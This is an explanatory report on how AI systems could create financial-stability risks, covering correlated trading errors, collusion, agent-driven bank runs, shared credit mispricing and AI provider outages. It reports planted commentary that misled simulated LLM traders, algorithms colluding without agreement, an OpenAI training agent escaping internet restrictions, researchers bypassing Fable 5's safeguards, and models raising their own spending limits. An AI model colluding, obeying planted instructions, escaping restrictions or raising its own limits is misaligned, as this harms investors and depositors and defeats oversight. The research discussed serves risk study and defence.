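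There is even less evidence for the finding about providers. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs with a shared provider. A test with three such pairs could easily miss a real effect. Ross and colleagues infer that using models from more providers would not address the main cause of correlation. This experiment can't establish that, though it may be right, and it fits with Kim and colleagues' finding that sharing a company had a small effect on one of their two leaderboards.

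Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder can include well-reasoned responses, so a correlated remainder isn't necessarily a mistake. If analysts are gloomy about a company and every capable model buys slightly fewer of its shares, the models' remainders will match because they have all understood the analysts correctly. To find out whether similar behaviour helps or harms, the researchers had to put the models in a market.

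### Better prices from honest information

The simulated market had one asset, a market maker and a mixture of language-model traders and "noise traders", which bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 of 100, and fell to 90 in round 66. In each round, the language models saw the current price, recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. They then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much to trade. The price rose if the traders together bought more than they sold, and fell if they sold more.

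As language models replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. This held for all three models tested, with five runs for each setting. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error depended on how strongly they reacted to the gap:

| Model | Strength of reaction to the gap (λ) | Average distance of the price from true value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
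| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Correlated trading can make a market work better. If every agent correctly sees that a share is too cheap, their buying quickly corrects the price. The comparison favoured the language models, though, because their competitors traded at random and the models received an estimate of what the share was worth. Real traders have to work out a company's value themselves, and they often disagree about it.

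Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. This result doesn't support the idea in the paper's title, but three models are too few for it to be strong evidence against it.

### What false commentary did

Ross and colleagues then gave all the agents the same eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In one version, these were a mixture of ordinary remarks, such as a report that the company had beaten its earnings forecast. In the other, all eight contained the claim that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to trade on a lower figure.

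With the ordinary remarks, language models still tracked the true value better than noise traders did, and all their orders pushed the price towards it. With the false commentary, the pricing error grew as the share of language models increased. When all the traders were language models, the error was five to seven times that in a market of only noise traders, which didn't read the commentary and so couldn't be misled by it. The share of language models' orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku and 42% for Claude Sonnet.

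Mixing models from different providers might not have helped much. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a part shared by models of one family, a part shared by all agents because of their common circumstances, and a part unique to each agent. Mixing families varies the first part but not the second. The false commentary belongs to the second part because every agent reads it. So do the agents' identical starting portfolios, which cause them to run out of cash or shares at about the same time. Banks with similar risk limits could face the same problem. The researchers derived the limited benefit of mixing models from their equations. Each market simulation used only one language model, so they didn't test whether a mixture would do better.

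It is also hard to judge how gullible the agents were. In each round, the commentary repeated a reason to distrust the estimate eight times, with nothing to contradict it, and included instructions on how to respond. Such warnings are sometimes true, for example when a researcher discovers that a company has faked its sales, so an agent that always ignored them would also trade badly. The experiment had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with the same commentary.

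Each setting with commentary had only three runs, and the market had one asset. The simulation with only language models also had no fund that had checked the company's accounts. In a real market, such a fund could profit by buying from the misled agents, which would push the price back up.

This result also falls short of demonstrating a crash like the one in 2010. An agent that believes a share worth $120 is worth only $87 will sell at $100, but it has a reason to buy at $80. Such traders hold the price near the wrong value but don't necessarily keep pushing it down. A downward spiral requires falling prices to cause more selling, for example when growing losses force investors who have borrowed money to sell. The paper describes no such borrowing, so its results support the claim that shared false information can cause a large, synchronised error in prices, but they don't show how much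 selling that error would trigger in a market with debt.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

A Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), seems at first to contradict these results. Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on herding, which means that many market participants take the same action at the same time. They replaced the financial professionals in the original experiment with language models. Each trader receives a private clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. The experiment tests whether traders act on their clues or follow the others.

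Copying other traders can be reasonable. Suppose each trader has a private clue about whether an asset is a good buy, each clue is right 70% of the time, and the price is fixed. The first two traders buy because their clues are favorable. A third trader with an unfavorable clue should infer that two of the three clues are favorable, which makes the asset 70% likely to be a good buy. The third trader therefore buys too, and so should everyone after that, whatever their own clues. Economists call this an information cascade. Later trades add no information, so a hundred people may be relying on two clues. In most markets the price rises as people buy, which makes copying less attractive, but cascades still occur in experiments.

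*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports Hansen and Lee's finding that language models followed their private clue 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for human professionals. Cascades occurred in 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans', so on this test, language models would make markets calmer.

The two studies test different reasons for acting alike, so they don't really conflict. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own clue and tested whether it would copy others. Ross and colleagues gave all the agents the same commentary and tested how they would respond. Relying on its own reading of the evidence helps prevent an agent from copying others, but if a thousand agents read the same evidence in the same way, they will all do the same thing even without copying. Hansen and Lee's result is therefore reassuring only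 to the extent that trading agents would really have private information. A fund with its own analysts may have a lot, whereas thousands of small investors who ask the same chatbot about the same headline would have very little.

Hansen and Lee also found that explicitly telling the models to maximise profit, as a trading firm probably would, could get them to herd when herding was profitable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that the risk of extreme losses is the same whether or not herding is rational for the individual trader, since the traders end up with the same positions either way. According to the paper, keeping the environments in which agents interact independent of one another helps prevent this kind of copying, but using different underlying models doesn't.

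Agents may also behave less predictably when they trade with each other for many rounds than when they make a single decision. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language-model agents in simulated asset markets and concluded that such markets can behave in many different ways, which makes it hard to predict whether a price bubble will form. It also warns that models trying to maximise their earnings can use sophisticated strategies that may make prices more volatile. Hansen and Lee's result is reassuring about one well-understood cause of bubbles, but a regulator can't use it to predict how a whole market of such agents would behave.

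### Collusion without an agreement

Trading agents might also learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. Suppose two funds both know that a share is worth more than its price. If both buy heavily, the price rises at once and each makes $2 million a day. If both buy cautiously, the price rises slowly and each makes $4 million a day. A fund that buys heavily while the other buys cautiously makes $5 million, so each is tempted to buy heavily. Human traders who agreed to buy cautiously would be colluding.

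Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which algorithms learned to trade by trial and error. The algorithms earned profits above the competitive level, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

The study identifies two ways this can happen. In one, the algorithms learn to punish a fund that trades too heavily. If the price moves more than it should when everyone is holding back, they all start to trade heavily for a while. In the example, a fund that does this gains an extra $1 million on the first day and then loses $2 million a day for as long as the punishment lasts, so it learns to hold back. This works only if there is little random trading, because otherwise the algorithms can't tell from the price whether a fund has traded too heavily.

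The other way requires only a shared flaw in how the algorithms learn, not punishment. Heavy buying is risky and sometimes loses money through bad luck. After such a loss, an algorithm may rate heavy buying as a bad strategy and hardly ever try it again, so it never corrects the mistake. If all the algorithms learn this way, they all become too cautious and all profit from it. The harm again comes from similarity, because an algorithm that learned differently might keep trying heavy buying, learn that it is profitable, and compete away the others' profits.

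American Banker quoted Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, as saying theoretical studies find that some AI trading algorithms can learn to collude "without explicit coordination or intent". This would make enforcement difficult, since investigators would find no agreement in the firms' messages.

The algorithms in the study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji were not language models. They learned from a very large number of simulated trades, while a firm that rents a language model usually gets one whose training is finished. Such a model might collude because its training text described collusion, or because it works out that trading less aggressively is profitable, but the study didn't test either of these mechanisms.

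Most of the time, collusion would do a different kind of harm from a crash, costing other investors a little on each trade and making prices less informative. It could also make a crash worse if market makers' agents learned to offer smaller amounts or worse prices, because each sale would then move the market further and k would rise. This is plausible, but the simulations of collusion didn't test it.

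### What central banks fear and what they are testing

Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the ability to trade without moving the price much. Jakubowski (2026) reported the remarks in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

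Hall had set out the reasoning two years earlier in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Regulation Tomorrow (2024), a website on financial regulation, summarised his argument that a trading algorithm can go wrong in two ways. It can misread its situation, like an image-recognition program that mistakes a slightly altered picture of a panda for a gibbon. It can also pursue the wrong goal competently, like the imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. A trading algorithm with no goal except profit might learn that collusion or unstable prices are profitable.

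In October 2025, between the two warnings, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding and closer links between important markets, such as the British government bond market, as possible future risks.

In her June speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden expressed a similar concern about agents that respond in the same way to the same triggers. According to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, she thought the danger would be greater if the agents' objectives drifted from those their owners had set. She also raised the possibility of circuit breakers that would stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a meltdown.

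CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported in November that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr was worried about herd-like trading and self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets. The article also cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of the people contacted named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The concerns it lists for those people are cyberattacks, complex financing of AI companies and disappointing AI earnings, so the survey figure is weak evidence of concern about trading agents.

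These warnings show that senior officials take the mechanism seriously, but the warnings are mostly based on the kind of reasoning and simulation described above, so they don't add much independent evidence. Central banks are now trying to produce such evidence. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building a simulated market in which language-model agents act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money between investments. They plan to compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, and to vary the conditions to see what makes decisions more or less correlated.

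According to a BIS poster, the project will also examine amplification under stress and test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. This could fill some of the gaps left by Ross and colleagues. Managers that follow sensible rules are a more demanding comparison than traders that act at random, and tests under stress could show whether falling prices lead the agents to sell more. But the project's description doesn't mention human participants, so the project may not show whether the agents would be more dangerous than the people they replace.

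Project Logos has announced its aims but no findings yet. The BIS described it as ongoing in June 2026, and Business Quarter still reported it as work in progress in late November.

### How far away autonomous trading is

St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but they also know what their firms allow. Their view fits the Bank of England's survey, in which few firms expected to let agents execute trades soon.

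The shared misreading that Ross and colleagues simulated could still happen when people make the final decision. In June, Breeden said that investors were mostly using AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but a false story could enter at that stage. If a hundred fund managers ask similar models to summarise the same misleading news, they may each decide to sell on the same morning. They would act over minutes or hours instead of milliseconds, so buyers would have more time to respond than they had in 2010. None of the experiments measured how often a manager in that position would notice the mistake.

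## How AI agents could speed bank runs and misprice credit

When a fund manager takes an hour to sell, other investors have an hour to find the money to buy. Banks depend on delays like this because they lend for years with money that most depositors can withdraw immediately.

### Why a sound bank can run out of money

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of deposits, $15 billion in cash, and loans and bonds worth $95 billion. It owns $10 billion more than it owes. If its depositors withdraw their money over several months, it might sell the loans and bonds for 95% of their value, which together with the cash would pay everyone. If they all withdraw today, it has to sell immediately and might get only 80%. The sale would then raise $76 billion, so the bank could pay out $91 billion and the last depositors in the queue would lose $9 billion.

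The bank could survive a smaller rush. It loses $1 for every $4 it raises at these prices, so its $10 billion cushion lasts until it has raised $40 billion. Together with the cash it already holds, that covers withdrawals of up to $55 billion. If depositors quickly take out more than that, the bank becomes insolvent even though its loans were sound.

A depositor who expects most of the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw before them, even if the bank is well managed. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig analysed this problem in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In their model, each depositor does best by doing what they expect the others to do, whether that is to stay or to withdraw.

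The speed of withdrawals determines what prices a bank gets for its assets and whether it can borrow instead of selling them. The IMF noted in *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) that a bank facing slow withdrawals can look for other funding or sell assets, but fast withdrawals can bring it down before it does either.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

People can already empty a bank quickly without AI agents. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025). Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress later that month that another $100 billion had been due to leave the next day. Regulators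 closed the bank that morning. Together, the two amounts came to more than four-fifths of its deposits.

PYMNTS, in *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack*, attributes the collapse to interest-rate risk, liquidity pressure and a concentrated group of depositors, not to AI or fraud. Many of those depositors knew the same venture capitalists, who urged them to withdraw their money, which they could do from their phones.

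The bank had about a day and a half, including two nights, between the announcement and its closure, which was too little time to pledge enough collateral to borrow what it needed from the Federal Reserve. Agents would therefore speed up runs that are already too fast for the existing defences.

### What agents would change

Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reported that Barr returned to the subject in a speech in Milan in November 2026. He said customers have so far had to order each transfer themselves, but an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of instability and move the money immediately. If many customers used similar agents, he said, runs could happen in minutes, before banks could manage their cash or regulators could step in.

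Agents would also make it worthwhile to withdraw deposits over smaller risks. Suppose a company has $1 million above the insurance limit and would lose 10% of it, or $100,000, if the bank failed. It should move the money once the chance of failure multiplied by $100,000 exceeds the cost of moving. If the move takes $1,000 of a finance director's time, the threshold is a 1% chance of failure. If an agent can do it for $10, the threshold drops to 0.01%. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably, so a slightly alarming article could push an agent's estimate above the threshold.

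Fintech Takes describes how AI agents could cause a bank run that nobody intended. Uninsured depositors tell their agents to minimise the risk of loss. Each agent reads the bank's press release, concludes that the bank has become riskier, and moves its own customer's money. Each withdrawal is sensible for that customer, but together the withdrawals make the bank fail.

Similar agents make this worse because they tend to make the same decision, for the same reasons that models' errors coincide. Suppose that after some bad news each depositor in the $100 billion bank has a 30% chance of withdrawing everything. If thousands of depositors of similar size decide separately, about $30 billion leaves and the bank survives. If they all use agents that reach the same decision, the average withdrawal is still $30 billion, but there is a 70% chance that nobody withdraws and a 30% chance that everyone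 does, which destroys the bank.

Most of the time, though, agents would move deposits to earn more interest. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* cites Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who compared American checking accounts paying about 0.1% with alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the difference is at least $320 a year. Such moves could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate in the article. Customers would gain a lot. In *The Mills Review*, the FCA counts £300 billion in low-interest British accounts as one of the weaknesses that AI could help correct.

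A steady loss of cheap deposits could make a bank run more likely. When interest rates rise quickly, a bank's older bonds lose value, and its customers have more reason to look for better rates elsewhere. If agents move customers' money within days, the bank may have to sell the bonds at a loss, which may frighten depositors who didn't care about the interest.

### Experiments with simulated depositors

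In *Bank Run, Interrupted*, Kazinnik (2024) used a language model to simulate a survey of depositors. She gave the model the demographic characteristics of different people and asked how each would respond to a bank run. The pattern of simulated withdrawals across demographic groups agreed with earlier empirical studies.

In a later version of *Bank Run, Interrupted*, the synthetic depositors see a viral post that spreads panic about a bank, and Kazinnik randomly varies what else they see. The survey in the online appendix has eight conditions, including an email or text message from the bank, a message from the president or the Federal Reserve, a cautionary tale and a placebo. Respondents choose whether to withdraw and explain why. After checking the synthetic answers against human ones, Kazinnik varies the tone, strength and content of the messages. She then puts the estimated chances of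 withdrawal into a network model in which one depositor's withdrawal can spread to others nearby.

Having a language model imitate customers is a cheap way to find out which messages might be worth testing on real ones. It is much less useful for predicting how agents that hold real money would behave. An agent acting for a customer would have its own instructions, such as to protect the balance or find the best rate, and might ignore an email that would have reassured the customer.

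The checks against human answers also have limits. Language models are trained on a lot of text about bank runs, including Silicon Valley Bank's, so a model could match earlier findings partly because they were in its training data. And even an accurate estimate of each depositor's chance of leaving doesn't show whether depositors will leave together. In the example above, a survey would give the same 30% whether $30 billion was sure to leave or all $100 billion might.

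*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) comes closer to modelling a run as it happens. At each step, a language model chooses one depositor's action, given the bank's liquid and long-term assets, its total deposits, a score for its probability of default, and posts by the depositor's neighbours. The prompt describes a depositor with more than the $250,000 that American deposit insurance covers and a low, medium or high tolerance for risk.

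However, the model's prompt also includes the information that it is simulating a depositor "during a possible bank run". On an ordinary day, real depositors get neither such a strong hint nor an accurate probability of default. A real agent would have to judge from news and published accounts whether anything was wrong, and agents could all make the same mistake in that judgment. Neither study gives agents control of real bank accounts, so neither can establish how much faster a run with agents would be.

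### What consumer agents may do now

For now, most large American banks don't let outside agents move money. Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September 2026, seems to have prompted the restrictions. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* put Muse's downloads at more than 10 million. In the week from 13 October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab said they blocked outside agents from acting in customer accounts, according to National Law Review. Wells Fargo's new terms, however, which took effect on 24 November, allow agents at the customer's own risk.

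Customers at JPMorgan and Citigroup can still let outside software read their balances through approved connections, and Schwab is developing a similar service. Some banks are also building their own tools. JPMorgan is working on one called Smart Cash that sweeps up spare money, PYMNTS reported in *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

The banks' main public reason is security. When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank can't distinguish it from the customer or tell what the customer has allowed it to do. Some customers had given agents their passwords without the bank's approval, and some agents had contacted bank call centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

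But banks also have a financial reason to keep agents out. Albu (2026) reported in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that American lenders were telling regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more. Blocking agents protects customers from theft, but it also protects the bank from competition, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more to the bank.

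The threat is small so far. Each week, Schwab blocks 10 to 20 attempts by outside AI agents to move money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses to customers.

Agents already make many payments in cryptocurrency. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* cites a count of more than 138 million payments by AI systems over x402, a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models, so although they show that agents can make payments in large numbers, they don't show that people trust agents with their savings.

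The restrictions may not last. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is planning a "Know Your Agent" protocol to let agents transact securely, and the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity and authority, as Legal 500 reported. The Bank of England also considered the limits on consumer agents in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). Business Quarter reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee wants safeguards to grow with agents' authority. It is still unsettled who pays when an agent's payment goes wrong.

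### What could slow a run by agents

Deposit insurance removes most households' reason to run, because a customer whose whole balance is insured loses nothing when the bank fails. An agent that understands this has no reason to move the money except to get a better rate or avoid a short interruption. Agents could even make the system safer by spreading large balances across banks in quiet times. If a company with $1 million kept $250,000 at each of four banks, all of it would be insured. The danger is greatest at banks like Silicon Valley Bank, where more than 90% of deposits by value were uninsured. The American government guaranteed all the deposits after the bank failed, but depositors couldn't count on that beforehand.

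Payments also have built-in delays, such as daily limits and identity checks. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and Barr has called for explicit consent to each action. These measures would restore only some of the time that agents save, because a customer whose agent sends an alarming message will probably approve the transfer. Even an agent that can only read balances could send that message to a million customers at once.

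A spending limit on an AI agent works only if the agent can't change it. BTC-ECHO describes a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without human approval. A bank would need to enforce such limits in its own systems, where the agent can't reach them.

Agents might also keep their owners calm. Cyprus Mail describes a British study that warned of AI-generated stories claiming that customers' money isn't safe at their bank. An agent could check such a story, find no support for it and remind its owner about deposit insurance. Hansen and Lee found that language models copied other traders less than professionals did, which gives some support to this hope. But false commentary badly misled the trading agents that Ross and colleagues tested.

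Calm agents could still cause a bank run. An agent for an uninsured depositor may know that a rumour about the bank is false and still expect other agents to act on it. Withdrawing first is then the right decision, and an agent that reasons better may reach it sooner. Agents could prevent this kind of run only if they had good reason to expect one another to leave their clients' money in the bank. Deposit insurance or a credible promise of central bank lending can provide that reason.

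### How many lenders could underprice the same risk

A shared model can also weaken banks without any agents, over years rather than minutes, by mispricing their loans. Suppose that lenders use the same model to set interest rates, and lose half of every loan that defaults. The model predicts that 2% of loans will default in an ordinary year and 4% in a recession. The prediction for ordinary years is correct. But because many of the borrowers sell to the same few customers, which the model doesn't account for, 12% will default in a recession.

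The model's predictions match the results in every test until the next recession. Then the lenders lose 6% of their loans' value in one year instead of the expected 2%. If a lender has capital worth 10% of its loans, the unexpected loss uses up two-fifths of that capital. The losses appear late because the error concerns a rare event, and all the lenders suffer them at once because they made the same error.

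Competition normally gives lenders some warning that they are underpricing loans. A bank that offers a much lower rate than its rivals can check whether they know something it doesn't. If all the banks use the same model, their rates agree, and the agreement looks like confirmation. A lender with a better model would charge more and lose business for years before a recession showed that its rates were right. Independent models also lead to underpriced loans, because borrowers tend to choose whichever lender most underestimates their risk, but the lenders' worst mistakes then involve different borrowers.

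In its April 2025 paper, the Bank of England described how such a weakness could become systemic. Many firms might rely on the same open-source components or data libraries, which contain an unknown error or bias. If the error or bias leads to losses, several important firms would suffer them together and may cut lending to the rest of the economy, or a loss of confidence may spread the trouble to other firms.

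How quickly an insurer discovers a pricing error depends on what it covers. Motor insurers receive many small claims, so losses from a model that underprices young drivers will probably show up in their accounts quickly, and they can change their prices every year. An error in pricing flood risk could stay hidden until one large storm produces claims at every insurer that used the model.

The Bank compared this danger with the 2008 financial crisis, in which collective mispricing of risk helped to fuel a debt bubble. Banks had pooled mortgages and sold claims on the pools, and the safest claims lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted. For example, a claim on 100 mortgages might lose money only if more than 20 default. If each mortgage has an independent 5% chance of defaulting, this happens about once in 48 million trials. If instead 40% of borrowers default in a housing slump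 that comes one time in twenty, and about 3% default otherwise, the average default rate is still 5%, but the claim loses money about one time in twenty. Many investors and rating agencies relied on models that greatly underestimated how many mortgages could default together.

The comparison shows that shared mispricing can do enormous damage, but not that AI will cause it. Lenders and rating agencies before 2008 also earned fees from optimistic assumptions, and heavy borrowing made the losses much worse. Better models could reduce such errors, and the Bank expects AI might help lenders find creditworthy small companies that they now refuse.

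The Bank's paper described the use of AI in credit risk management as "in its infancy" overall, although insurers already used AI widely for pricing and underwriting. The lending techniques it named were established ones such as gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees, not language models. Studies of language models' shared errors therefore don't measure the risk in those systems. Those studies become more relevant as lenders use language models to read accounts and draft credit assessments. A few years without unusual losses would be weak evidence that those assessments are sound, because a shared error of this kind would produce no unusual losses until a recession.

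## What happens when a shared AI provider stops or changes

When an AI provider stops responding, its customers usually notice within minutes, and they may all look for a replacement at the same time. A shared error in pricing loans, by contrast, can stay hidden for years.

Suppose that a hundred hospitals rent the same language model to draft the letters patients take home at discharge. In an outage, doctors have to write the letters themselves. After a faulty update, the model might still run but produce letters that the hospitals' software can't read. The hospitals would find it harder to notice if the provider changed the model without telling anyone and the letters started to leave out some warnings about side effects. The provider could also retire the model on an announced date, suspend it as unsafe, or refuse to supply the company that sells the hospitals their software any longer.

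The harm from such a common shock would depend largely on how much warning the hospitals got and whether another provider could take over.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted organisations. On 12 June, the American government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

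Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

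*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reported that businesses, software developers and individual subscribers all lost access to Fable 5. But the model had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The organisations with Mythos 5 may have lost more, because they were using it to defend against cyberattacks.

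Some fallbacks that seem sensible would have failed during the suspension. A firm that rented Fable 5 through two cloud companies would have lost access through both. A British bank would have lost access even if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. An older Claude model would have worked, but it wouldn't help in an outage of all Anthropic's services.

Another provider's model might not have been a safe choice either. Amazon's report included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result. If the finding is correct, a government that applied the same standard to every provider could have suspended several of their models on the same evening.

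### A pause at OpenAI and a threat to Cursor

A provider may also stop its own models. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got round restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI responded by pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software. If a provider paused tool use in a commercial service, a bank's chatbot could still answer questions, but the bank's agents couldn't make payments or change records.

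OpenAI's customers don't seem to have experienced this. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI saying it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, which suggests the pause mainly affected its own research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October. The episode shows that a provider may stop its best models for 11 days when it finds a gap in its safety controls. A provider that is quick to do this is in one respect a less dependable supplier, so customers who choose a careful provider still need a fallback.

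OpenAI's dispute over Cursor, a popular programming tool, was purely commercial. After the rocket and AI company SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cut-off date of 12 November, which gave the longest notice its contract provided. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

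Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) described several ways developers could have got round the cut-off. They could have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, but this wouldn't have restored autocomplete or background agents. They could also have switched to another provider's model within Cursor. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of the tool's model traffic, though he had reason to play down the loss.

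In the end, OpenAI didn't cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed Cursor to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement includes the newer GPT-6 models, whereas in August OpenAI had said it would supply no new models to Cursor.

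The main harm was probably uncertainty. For three months, a company whose programmers used Cursor with OpenAI's models had to decide whether to prepare for a loss of access that never happened. The uncertainty came from a change-of-ownership clause in a contract between two of its suppliers, which the company may never have seen.

### Retired models and changed models

Providers regularly retire old models, usually with plenty of warning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of planned removals, the company told developers on 8 May 2026 that it would remove two of its GPT-5 chat models on 10 August. It gave almost six months' notice for a product called Agent Builder.

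Companies that resell access to models set their own dates for withdrawing them. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* warned users of its data service that any query naming Claude Opus 4 would fail after 1 May unless they changed the name. Snowflake also dropped two OpenAI models, including OSS 120B. Heroku (2026), which hosts other companies' software, announced that requests to several models would return an error from mid-July and recommended that users move to the same OSS 120B model.

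| What customers were due to lose | Time between notice and planned loss |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None |
| Several models on Heroku | About a month from formal deprecation |
| OpenAI's models in Cursor | 76 days |
| Two GPT-5 chat models | 94 days |
| OpenAI's Agent Builder | 180 days |

Before it shuts down a model, Heroku attaches a warning to each of the model's replies, but puts it in a header that most users never look at. If nobody maintains a program that relies on the model, the warning could go unread, and the program could fail on the same day at every firm that still uses it.

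Changing the model name in a program may take minutes, but checking that the new model handles the firm's cases properly can take weeks. A bank that has trained its own version of a model has more to redo, because OpenAI stops running such versions when it retires the underlying model. Retirement can also move firms onto the same model. OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 as the replacement for both chat models it removed in August, so customers who had used different models may now be exposed to the same errors.

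A model can also change while keeping its name. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks potentially dangerous requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested Fable 5 in June would have needed to test it again, even though Anthropic announced the change.

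Firms would find an unannounced change much harder to spot. Suppose an update doubles a lending model's error rate from 2% to 4%, and each of twenty banks checks 100 loan files a month. On average, a bank would find four errors instead of two, which could easily be bad luck. If the banks pooled their results, they would find about 80 errors instead of 40, which would be very unlikely by chance, so they could discover the change within a month. A bank working alone might need much longer.

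Some updates fail more obviously, and these failures are likely to become more frequent. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England warned that AI is speeding up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. Firms therefore have to patch their systems faster and more often, which raises the risk of disruption if they handle the changes badly. If one update in a thousand causes a serious fault, a firm that updates monthly has about a 1% chance of such a fault each year, while a firm that updates daily has about a 31% chance. But delaying updates would give attackers more time to exploit the vulnerabilities.

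A provider can limit the damage by sending each update to a few customers first. This works well for an update that makes programs crash, but a small increase in wrong answers could go unnoticed in the trial and then reach everyone.

### How downtime adds up

Suppose a bank's payment agent depends on five services: a language model, a cloud service, a database, an identity check and a payment network. Each is available 99.5% of the time and fails independently of the others. All five are available at once 0.995⁵ ≈ 97.5% of the time, so the agent is unavailable for about nine days a year, although each service is down for less than two.

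A fallback provider reduces downtime. If the bank can use either of two independent providers, each down 0.5% of the time, it loses the model only when both are down, which happens 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.0025% of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. But if both providers run on the same cloud, and that cloud is down 0.1% of the time, the bank loses both for about nine hours a year.

| Arrangement | Approximate downtime per year |
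|---|---|
| One service | 44 hours |
| Five services that must all work | 9 days |
| Two independent providers, either of which is enough | 13 minutes |
| The same two providers on one shared cloud | 9 hours |

A third provider on the same cloud would save the bank less than 15 minutes a year. The nine hours remain however many such providers the bank adds, like the risk floor in correlated errors.

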